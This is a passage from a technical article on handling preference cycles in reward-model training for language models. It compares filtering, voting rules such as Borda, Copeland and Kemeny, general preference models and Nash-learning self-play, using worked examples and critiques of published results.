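Without a Condorcet winner, no answer satisfies every majority, but some choices are easier to defend than others. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, there is always a smallest top group whose members each beat every answer outside it. With one vote on every pair, the fitted scores rank every member of this group above every answer outside it, because if the group has $k$ of the $n$ answers, each member has at least $n-k$ wins and an answer outside has at most $n-k-1$. With many raters per pair, an answer outside the group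 can score higher than a member. In the five-rater example, C alone forms the top group, but A gets the highest score.

The top group doesn't determine the order of answers within a cycle. If one vote per pair produces a cycle of three answers, all three get the same score, and any preference the trained model shows among them must come from something other than the votes on that prompt. If one of the 20 raters were picked at random for each pair, A would be the recorded winner 31.5% of the time, C 22% and B 18%, and the remaining cases would be cycles.

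## Keeping one score per answer: relabel, filter, split or choose the rule openly

A developer can keep a scalar reward model and still decide how it resolves cycles, instead of leaving that to the sampling plan or the random seed. The right response depends on whether a cycle comes from chance, careless raters or people who want different things.

### More votes for chance, less weight for carelessness

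If a cycle may be due to chance, new votes are most useful on its narrowest majority, because there is no cycle unless that majority is real. Among the 20 raters, this is C's 11-to-9 majority over A. Detecting a 55% majority takes about 780 votes, which would cost $78 to $546 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per judgment that *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports for its trained raters. That is affordable for two models on a leaderboard but not for every prompt in a training set.

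The developer should fix the number of new votes in advance. Suppose 55% of the population prefers C to A. An analyst who starts with an 11 to 9 vote, adds one vote at a time and stops as soon as the pair ties would still make the cycle disappear 67% of the time.

Extra votes also change the sampling plan, which can change which answer comes first even when the win rates stay the same. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, A came first. If the C–A pair has 780 votes, still 55% of them for C, while the other two pairs have 20 each, the best-fitting scores put C first, about 0.18 above A. Dividing each vote's weight by the number of votes on its pair prevents this.

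Careless raters need a different remedy, which is to weight their votes by accuracy. If all raters are trying to identify the same better answer and each errs independently, the best weight for a rater with error probability $e$ is $\ln((1-e)/e)$. A rater who errs 10% of the time then counts 2.6 times as much as one who errs 30% of the time. Researchers can estimate these rates by having raters repeat comparisons, since the first rater would give the same answer on 82% of repeats and the second on 58%.

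The developer should measure raters' reliability by how consistently they answer repeated comparisons, not by how often they agree with the majority, which would penalize people for unusual preferences. Even a filter based on repeats can favor one kind of rater, as happened with the PluriHarms ratings, so the developer should also check which majority preferences the weights reverse.

### Separate scores for groups or criteria

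When raters want different things or judge by different criteria, the developer can fit a separate set of scores for each group or criterion. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs cycles from UltraFeedback by choosing the winner of each pair of answers on a different dimension, such as helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness. The ratings within each dimension form an order, so a separate score for each dimension would reproduce every choice without a cycle. Because the paper constructed these cycles from GPT-4's ratings, they don't show how many cycles in human comparisons separate scores would remove.

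One network can produce all the scores if it receives the group or criterion as an extra input. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) does something similar with a language model. Each training example contains one scenario, two opposing preferences stated in words, and an answer that suits each. The training loss adds the errors on both answers, so the model learns both sides of the conflict instead of an average.

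*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports informal evidence for labeling conflicting preferences. In early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Attaching a written description of the preference to each pair helped avoid this, though the researchers call these findings under-studied.

Giving every user the same answer still requires combining the separate scores into one. In the earlier example, the experts supply 40% of the judgments and rank the answers A, B, C. The beginners rank them C, B, A. If C's score is set to zero in both groups, the experts' scores are 5.89 for A and 2.94 for B, and the beginners' are −2.20 for A and −1.10 for B.

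| Way of combining the scores | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by share of judgments | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0 | A |
| Rescale each group to 0–1, then take the weighted average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | C |
| Rescale each group to 0–1, then take the lower score | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | B |

A wins the first row because the experts are nearly unanimous, which widens the gaps between their scores but doesn't mean they care more. Rescaling gives both groups the same range, and taking the lower score protects whichever group likes an answer less. Every row produces a ranking without a cycle, but the developer can't decide which one to use from the votes alone. If the user's group is known, the system can use that group's scores instead of combining the two.

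### Deleting the judgments that close a cycle

Filtering removes cycles from the data before training. The most direct way is to delete the smallest set of judgments whose removal breaks every cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use their shortcut for finding such a set, described earlier, in a training method called *topological consensus rewards*. They delete the judgments it picks out, then set each answer's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

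In their example, five answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that E beats B. Before filtering, B and C each win two comparisons and lose two, so they tie. Deleting E's win over B gives B a net score of 1 and leaves C at 0.

Once A is at the front, B and C have the same number of wins minus losses among the remaining answers, so the shortcut can choose either. If it chooses C, it deletes two judgments instead of one. A cycle of three single votes is more ambiguous, because deleting any one vote breaks the cycle and each deletion produces a different ranking. A filter, like a reward model, can therefore break ties without any sign that it has done so.

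The case for deleting these judgments depends on the assumption that a true ranking exists and errors are independent. Suppose the sixth-best answer beats the best by mistake. Each of the four answers ranked between them forms a cycle with those two if its comparisons with both are correct. If 90% of judgments are correct, the mistake creates about 3.2 such cycles on average. A correct judgment is part of a cycle only when another judgment in the cycle is wrong. When the mistake is between neighbors in the ranking, there are no answers between them to form these cycles, so this method will often miss it.

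Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter only with AI judges. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 user prompts, with a larger Qwen3 model as the judge, and had GPT-4.1 score the results on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Treatment of the judgments | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rates, with cycles left in | 51.6 |
| Conflicting judgments reversed | 51.0 |
| Scores from the Hodge decomposition | 52.5 |
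| Conflicting judgments deleted | 52.9 |

Each score is the average of five runs, with a standard deviation of about one point. The gain over win rates is about two standard errors, and the gain over the Hodge decomposition is well within the noise. On a smaller model, deletion scored 52.5 and win rates scored 51.9. The researchers take reversal's poor result as evidence that the conflicting judgments reflect uncertainty rather than firm beliefs in the wrong direction.

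*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also filters an AI judge's comparisons by arranging them in tournament graphs, but uses the cleaned data to train a better judge. Human raters agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the cleaned data. The model's judgments matched the human ones 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% on the cleaned data.

### Rechecking labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

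*Skywork-Reward-V2* treats cycles as signs that the labels in that region of the data need rechecking, rather than deleting the cycles one by one. Its two-stage curation reduced 40 million pairs to 26 million.

1. Language models describe each pair by task, objectivity, likely controversy, the qualities a good answer needs and guidelines for judging it.
2. People verify a small set of pairs, and the researchers test a reward model on this set. For each pair it gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs from the unverified data. For a pair it gets right with 60% confidence, they retrieve up to four.
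3. Language models relabel the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples. The researchers retrain the reward model and repeat the process, for eight rounds in all.
4. In the second stage, they train another reward model only on human-verified pairs. A remaining pair keeps its label if this model agrees with it and so does either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

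The researchers also flipped some of the discarded labels and trained on them, which raised the average benchmark score of their largest model from 85.8 to 88.6. In a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the process kept and 92% of those it flipped. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

This is good evidence that the process corrects bad labels, but weaker evidence that it handles human disagreement well. All the pairs with original human labels went into the first stage, so the flipped labels in this sample came from elsewhere. About three-quarters of the pairs also had objective answers. The researchers acknowledge that their detailed guidelines for raters may not capture minority preferences, and they don't report how many cycles the data had before or after curation.

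### When filtering removes real disagreement

If a cycle reflects real disagreement, filtering keeps some people's preferences and deletes others'. In the earlier example, the 60% agreement threshold removed the 11 raters' preference for C over A.

Checking labels against a reward model doesn't solve this problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to flag suspect labels in several datasets and finds that the model often scores the rejected answer higher, including in HelpSteer, where the labels come from people's average ratings. Such a check may catch real mistakes, but any model with one score per answer must contradict at least one judgment in every cycle, whether or not that judgment is mistaken. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* have the same limitation.

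One compromise is to remove errors and keep disagreements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out only logical contradictions and keeps variation in judgment. However, it defines disagreement as variation that leaves the preferred answer unchanged. In a majority cycle, people disagree about which answer is better, so this definition doesn't settle how to handle such cycles.

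Yu and colleagues found that people agree least on the comparisons that filtering discards. Those who filter can cite this as evidence that the comparisons are ambiguous, but firm preferences that differ between raters also lower agreement. Each of the 20 raters has a firm ranking, yet two of them judging a randomly chosen pair agree only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

One test that could decide the matter is whether the same people repeat their choices. The 20 raters would choose the same answers again, while people who were guessing would match their earlier choices only about half the time.

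The second is a fresh vote on the comparisons that the filter deleted. New raters should mostly choose the other answer if the deleted judgments were random errors, and mostly repeat the deleted choice if they came from real majorities. One new vote on each of 780 deleted judgments gives an 80% chance of detecting a 55% tendency either way. Factual and subjective prompts need separate tests, because many corrected errors on one kind could hide real disagreement on the other.

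### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

If the cycle remains after these checks and the developer still wants one ranking, an explicit voting rule can produce one. The three rules below give different results for the 20 raters.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A wins 23 individual comparisons, C 19 and B 18 | A, C, B | Broad support across all comparisons |
| Copeland | Each answer beats one rival and loses to one | Three-way tie | Every majority equally, whatever its size |
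| Kemeny | A, B, C agrees with 35 of the 60 votes, more than any other order | A, B, C | As many individual votes as possible |

Borda can rank another answer above a Condorcet winner, and so can an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which gives the same ranking as Borda when every pair has the same number of votes. Copeland and Kemeny always rank a Condorcet winner first. Copeland counts an 11-to-9 majority the same as a unanimous one, and it returns a tie in any cycle of three. The tie is useful if the developer wants to know that the majorities don't determine a winner.

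Kemeny keeps the two larger majorities among the 20 raters and overrules the narrowest. The result is fragile because the runner-up order, C, A, B, agrees with 33 votes. C would come first if two of the nine raters who prefer A to C changed their minds. Adding two more near-copies of C, as in the earlier example, makes B the winner under both Borda and Copeland but leaves Kemeny's order unchanged.

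With one vote per pair, Kemeny's order is the one that requires deleting the fewest votes. The filter used by Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore approximates a voting rule, even if its user thinks of it as data cleaning.

A developer can build each rule into a scalar reward model. For Borda, the developer gives every pair equal weight and fits the scores as usual. For Copeland, the developer replaces the votes on each pair with one majority label, as Xiao and colleagues propose, and adds a small penalty on large scores. The three answers in the cycle then get equal scores, so the trained language model produces them in the same proportions relative to each other as the reference model does, unless the developer sets a lottery over the answers instead.

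With the Kemeny rule, the developer fits the scores so that they follow the chosen order. For the 20 raters, A gets 0.20, and B and C tie at −0.10 because the votes alone would put C slightly above B, against the chosen order. The developer must add a gap by hand to separate them. The size of that gap is the developer's choice, just as the order is, and it matters because reinforcement learning magnifies small gaps.

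### Weighting majorities by their log-odds

Another explicit rule picks the order with the highest likelihood, which *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) defines as the product of the win rates that agree with the order. The order A, B, C has a likelihood of 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.189, and the next-best order, C, A, B, has 0.154. The rule amounts to a Kemeny rule that weights each majority by its log-odds.

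The weights can matter more than the number of majorities an order respects. In one of their examples with four items, the order A, B, D, C agrees with five of the six majorities, but it puts A above C despite a very strong preference for C over A. The most likely order is C, A, B, D, although it agrees with only four.

Finding the best order is computationally hard in general. Liu, Chen and Yan give a fast, exact method for data in which each item $i$ can be assigned two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, such that the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ equal $x_i y_j-y_i x_j$. The method treats each item's two numbers as an arrow on a plane, adds one more arrow that makes them all sum to zero, sorts the arrows by angle, and reads off the ranking starting after the added arrow. Three items always meet the condition, even in a cycle, but larger sets may meet it only approximately.

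They tested the method on AI judgments from Arena-Hard. The two-number form captured 89.2% of the squared log-odds, and in cases with a majority cycle, the method's shortfall from the best possible result was 44% smaller than Borda's. But the test measured success by the same likelihood that the method is designed to maximize, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the method's rankings. Log-odds also ignore sample size, so a 2-to-1 vote gets the same weight as a 200-to-100 vote.

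### What to publish with a dataset or reward model

Someone who downloads a filtered dataset or a trained reward model can't recover the cycles that its developer removed. A release should therefore include:

- The share of prompts or triples with a cycle, next to the share that a fitted model without cycles produces by chance. The number of answers per prompt and the treatment of ties belong here too.
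- The sampling plan, including the number of votes and raters on each pair, how the developer chose the pairs, and any filter on agreement or rater quality.
- The rule that resolved the cycles, any weights for groups or criteria, and the number of judgments it deleted or reversed.
- A list of the prompts on which the rule decided the winner. The developer can find them by applying Borda, Copeland and Kemeny to every prompt and marking those where the three don't agree on a single winner.
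- The original votes with anonymous rater identifiers, including deleted votes, so that others can apply a different rule.

A reward model's final scores on the listed prompts also need checking, because a network that shares features across prompts may not follow the chosen rule. For the 20 raters, the entry would list 20 votes on each pair, a cycle whose narrowest majority is 11 to 9, and A as the winner under Kemeny. It would add that A also wins under Borda, that the answers tie under Copeland, and that 11 of the 20 raters prefer C to A.

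## Models that can represent a cycle, and policies trained on them

A *general preference model* scores each pair of answers instead of scoring answers one at a time. It converts the pair score into a probability with the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model. The scores for A over B, B over C and C over A can match the 20 raters' log-odds of 0.85, 0.41 and 0.20 because they don't have to add up to zero, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. But a cycle has no highest-scoring answer, so the developer also needs a new goal for training the language model.

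### Reading both answers at once

The simplest pair model is a language model that takes the prompt and both answers together as input and predicts which answer a rater would choose. It can represent any cycle, but its prediction may change when the answers swap places. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Running the model in both orders and averaging the predictions removes it but doubles the compute.

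The computation a pair model needs also grows quickly with the number of answers, since $K$ answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A scalar reward model scores 64 answers in 64 passes, while a pair model needs 2,016 passes to score every pair, or 4,032 to score every pair in both orders.

### Turning answers into arrows

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces, reads each answer only once. It turns each answer into a vector, a short list of numbers, and calculates pair scores from the vectors. In the simplest version, answer $i$ gets two numbers, $(a_i, b_i)$, which define an arrow on a plane, as in *Close and Sort*. The score for $i$ over $j$ is

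$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j = L_i L_j \sin(\theta_j-\theta_i),$$

where $L$ is an arrow's length and $\theta$ its angle. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the score, a property called *skew-symmetry*, so the order of the answers can't affect the prediction.

Suppose the arrows for A, B and C all have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

| Answer | Arrow | Beats | Pair score | Win rate |
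|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 | 70% |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 70% |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 | 70% |

Each answer beats the one 120 degrees further around the circle. Arrows can also reproduce unequal majorities. For example, the arrows (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.85) for B and (−0.48, −0.20) for C give the 20 raters' log-odds. If every arrow's second number is 1, the pair score becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

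The full model uses longer vectors. Each successive pair of numbers defines an arrow on its own plane, and the model adds up the scores from all the planes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that $2n$ numbers per answer are enough to reproduce any log-odds among $n$ answers. In the proof, $n$ of the numbers identify the answer, and the other $n$ contain its log-odds against each of the others, divided by two. The trained models used only two to eight numbers per answer, rescaled every vector to length 1, and weighted the planes according to the prompt.

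### Adding a separate score for quality

A single plane can't represent both a cycle of three answers and a fourth answer that beats all three. In the example above, the three arrows add up to zero, so any fourth answer's scores against them also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves this limit for one plane and shows that two planes can represent some such cases. It also claims that, for any fixed number of planes, some cycle can't be represented together with a dominant answer. The example in its proof doesn't establish this for two or more planes, because it repeats the same circle on every plane, and longer vectors on one plane would give the same win rates without using the others. A better example for two planes has five answers arranged in a circle, each beating the next two by the same margin. Reproducing those win rates takes both planes,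 and the five vectors again add up to zero.

The paper's solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score $r$ to the vectors:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i-r_j) + c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is a GPM pair score. A dominant answer can then have a high $r$ while the vectors represent the cycle among the others.

The two parts resemble those of the Hodge decomposition, but the second is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, which training doesn't guarantee. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, so the "cyclic" part also contained some of the ranking. The size of the cyclic part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic the raters' preferences are.

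### Tests on constructed cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests whether GPM can learn cycles, using the UltraFeedback cycles mentioned earlier, in which the criterion changes from pair to pair. The paper trains a scalar reward model and GPM, both starting from Google's small Gemma 2B model, on four datasets of 216 to 363 examples built from these cycles.

GPM predicted 100% of the choices in every dataset, while the scalar model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper compares the scalar model to random guessing, but the highest possible score for any ranking is 66.7%, because a ranking must get at least one of the three choices in a cycle of three wrong. Three of the scalar model's four scores were close to that maximum.

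GPM's perfect score shows that it can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that human comparisons contain them. The test was also fairly easy. It used the training dataset, although with different comparison pairs. Since the dataset consisted of cycles, a model that had learned this could infer the third choice in a cycle from the other two.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth answer that beats the other three on every criterion. Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognize the dominant answer, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage sooner than a GPM with four numbers per answer and was more accurate at the end. A GPM with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. A scalar model could in principle reach 83% on these data by getting all three comparisons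 with the dominant answer right and two of the three in the cycle.

### Do ordinary benchmarks show a benefit?

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. RewardBench 2 is a harder version in which the model usually has to pick the best of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best vector length tested for each model.

| Test | Scalar | GPM | Hybrid |
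|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, original experiment | 74.85 | 82.29 | |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, retrained | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, original experiment | 90.56 | 91.90 | |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, retrained | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

In the original experiment, GPM scored 7.44 points higher than the scalar model on Gemma 2B. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both models and found a gain of 1.23 points, mainly because its scalar model scored about five points higher than the original one. Choosing the best vector length by benchmark score also favors the vector models, since the scalar model has only one version.

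These gains can't come from predicting cycles in the benchmark, because each RewardBench question has one answer marked as better, so a scalar model could score 100%. A pair model might still learn a cleaner ranking by storing cycles from its training data separately, but we would need evidence that the training data contain cycles. Extra outputs and prompt-dependent weights are simpler explanations for the gains. A fairer comparison would give a scalar model the same extra capacity, then test both on human comparisons with closed triangles. On held-out Arena votes, pair models barely improved on Bradley-Terry.

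*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* cites the hybrid model's results on questions with several equally correct answers as evidence that the model handles complex preferences. With Llama, the hybrid model scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for the other two models. The spacing between the reported scores implies about 102 questions, so the difference is one question. Other differences of under a point may also be noise, since removing one component from the larger hybrid model raised its average by 0.37 points in one case and 0.58 in another.

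### What to optimize when no answer is best

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the answer that a rater would prefer. The goal is a model $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

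Because both players have the same options, each can guarantee a win rate of at least 50%. The solution may be a mixture, which gives each answer with a fixed probability, and no alternative beats it more than half the time. Voting theorists call this solution a *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965.

For a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

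| Answer | Majority between the other two | Points above 50% | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C, 60% | 10 | 2/7, or 29% |
| B | C over A, 55% | 5 | 1/7, or 14% |
| C | A over B, 70% | 20 | 4/7, or 57% |

Against an opponent that always answers A, this mixture wins

$$\tfrac{2}{7}(0.50)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.30)+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.55)=0.50,$$

and the result is the same against B or C.

C gets the most weight, although the scalar fit ranks A first. C loses only to B, and an opponent that often answers B does badly because A beats B 70% of the time. Mixing answers has a better worst case than always giving the same one. A model that always answers A wins only 45% of the time against C, and one that always answers C wins only 40% of the time against B.

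Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers. In their earlier example, where a fourth answer beats all three answers in a cycle, the model always gives the fourth answer.

They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it preserves them only when there is no Condorcet winner. An answer that beats each rival with 51% of the vote still gets all the probability. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match each answer's support among raters. A is the first choice of 45% of the 20 raters but gets 29%, while C is the first choice of 40% and gets 57%.

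Their result that Condorcet winners are rare among many answers applies to small panels, as explained earlier. If a whole population's win rates follow the Luce model, Nash learning on those rates would produce only the answer with the highest weight.

In practice, both players also pay a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The solution then satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\text{ beats }\pi)/\tau},$$

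where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the probabilities are:

| Penalty strength $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Approaching zero | 29% | 14% | 57% |

C comes first only if $\tau$ is below about 0.045. These values aren't comparable with the penalties in the earlier scalar example, because win rates and scores have different scales.

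### Training by self-play

*Self-play preference optimization* (SPPO) approximates the solution by training a model against its own current version. Each round updates the probabilities by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\text{ beats }\pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In the experiments in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the language model writes five answers to each prompt. A preference model estimates each answer's average win rate against the five, and training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time. The researchers repeat this for three rounds.

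Three rounds may be too few. The convergence proof applies to the average of the models from all rounds, and the distance between that average and the solution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. For the 20 raters' win rates, starting from equal probabilities with $\eta=5$, three exact updates give A 57%, B 14% and C 29%, while the solution has A's and C's shares the other way round. A rises first because it has the highest average win rate against an even mixture, and C starts to gain on it only in the fourth round.

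IPO, a related method, trains against a fixed opponent, so each answer has one average win rate, which works like a scalar score. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, the win rates are 55% for A, 48% for C and 47% for B, the same order that Borda gives. Training against a fixed opponent can therefore break ties silently even with a pair model.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a version of self-play called General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses log-odds instead of win rates. For the 20 raters, this barely changes the solution, which becomes 28% for A, 14% for B and 58% for C. But log-odds give lopsided majorities more influence than win rates do. If A beat B 99% of the time, C would get 88% under log-odds and 77% under win rates.

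### What the trained models gained

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained Llama 3 8B with each combination of preference model and self-play method. It evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers against a reference model's. The table shows results after three rounds, with the scalar model's figure before GPM's.

| Method and preference-model size | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
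|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12%, 45.61% | 40.01%, 36.06% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20%, 48.25% | 42.21%, 37.74% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92%, 41.64% | 42.55%, 39.45% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56%, 41.54% | 40.37%, 38.98% | 1,969, 3,249 |

GPM raised the ordinary win rate in all four settings but lowered the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The paper suggests that GPM may better recognize the value of comprehensive answers. The simpler explanation that training with GPM made the model write longer answers, which the judge then favored, fits the results equally well.

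*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports better length-controlled results for its hybrid model. With a 2B preference model, SPPO reached 40.08% using scalar scores, 40.25% using GPM and 43.00% using the hybrid. Changing the weights of the hybrid's two parts from round to round raised the hybrid's result to 44.75%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a human evaluator on 442 of 500 pairs.

The schedule's results suggest that the useful signal comes mostly from the ranking part. In round $t$, the schedule multiplies the ranking part by $1+\lambda/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1-\lambda/\sqrt{t}$. With the recommended $\lambda=1$, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and a weight of 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the ranking part. With an 8B preference model, this schedule reached 41.90%. Equal weights reached 40.62%, and the reverse schedule, which starts with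 the cyclic part alone, reached 38.66%.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from GPM. The method generates eight answers to each prompt and, on each plane, averages each answer's scores against the others. It then rescales these averages so that every plane has the same spread, and adds them up across planes. With GPT-4 Turbo again as the judge, the trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for similar training with a scalar reward model.

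Most of this gain depended on the number of planes. The win rate was 44.21% with one plane and 56.51% with three. The ability to represent a simple cycle doesn't explain the difference, since one plane can already do that. Averaging also removes much of the cyclic information, because each answer in a perfect three-answer cycle has an average score of zero.

Umer and colleagues instead credit the separate planes with keeping any one quality, such as length, from dominating training. When they rescaled all the planes together, the win rate fell by about four points and the average answer grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. This supports using several dimensions of quality, whether or not preferences are cyclic. The main experiments used only one base language model, so the size of the gain may differ for other models.

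### The case for and against a lottery

A lottery resolves a cycle by an explicit rule that depends only on the win rates. With enough votes on every pair, oversampling one pair doesn't change the result, whereas it changed the winner under the scalar fit. If raters never compared a pair, however, its win rate is only the preference model's prediction.

Near-copies don't distort the result either. The three versions of C in the earlier example would split C's probability of 4/7 and leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged. Under average win rates, they moved B into first place.

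Nash learning's most useful advantage may be that it chooses majority winners, so a developer who wants them could prefer it even if cycles are rare. In the earlier example of five raters, it would choose C, the Condorcet winner, although the scalar model ranked A first.

The main objection to the lottery is that users may get different answers to the same question. In the earlier example about stopping sleeping pills, the three answers formed a symmetric cycle, so each would get a third of the probability, and one in three users would receive the answer with the wrong schedule. The developer could instead draw one answer per prompt and always use it, but that would break the tie at random and discard the other answers. Filtering out unsafe or false answers before the lottery makes more sense, since the lottery depends only on raters' preferences.

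Extra support can also make an answer less likely to appear, which would be hard to explain to the raters who gave that support. Suppose two of the raters who rank the answers C, B, A switch to C, A, B. A's majority over B grows from 14–6 to 16–4, but A's probability falls from 29% to 22%, while C's rises from 57% to 67%.

Self-play also takes more work than training once on a fixed set of comparisons, because every round requires new answers and new preference estimates. The cyclic structure measured in Arena votes is too small to justify the extra work by itself.

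### Noisy win rates

A preference model estimates win rates, and small errors in those estimates can change which answers the lottery includes. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that Nash learning finds the Condorcet winner when the win rates are exact, and point to a 2025 follow-up by Shi and colleagues on noisy win rates. Even with noisy estimates, the Condorcet winner still gets all the probability if its estimated win rate against every rival stays above 50%.

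Narrow winners can easily fail this condition. In the example of a fourth answer that beats a cycle of three, the fourth answer wins with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. If the preference model estimates the 51% majority at 49%, the fourth answer's probability falls from 100% to 25%. The answer it beats with 51% gets 50%, and one of the other two gets 25%.

The loss in win rate is much smaller. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the resulting mixture wins at least $50\%-\varepsilon$ of the time against any answer. Here it wins 49% of the time against the true winner. Noise can therefore greatly change which answers users see while hardly affecting how often raters prefer the model's answers.

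The running example is just as sensitive. If two of the 11 raters who prefer C to A changed their minds, A would become the Condorcet winner, and its probability would rise from 29% to 100%. Even if 55% of the population prefers C to A, a new panel of 20 would favor A about 25% of the time. A stronger penalty makes the result more stable. With $\tau=0.1$ and an even reference model, the same two changes would raise A's probability only from 44% to 60%. But the probabilities then depend more on the reference model and less on the raters.
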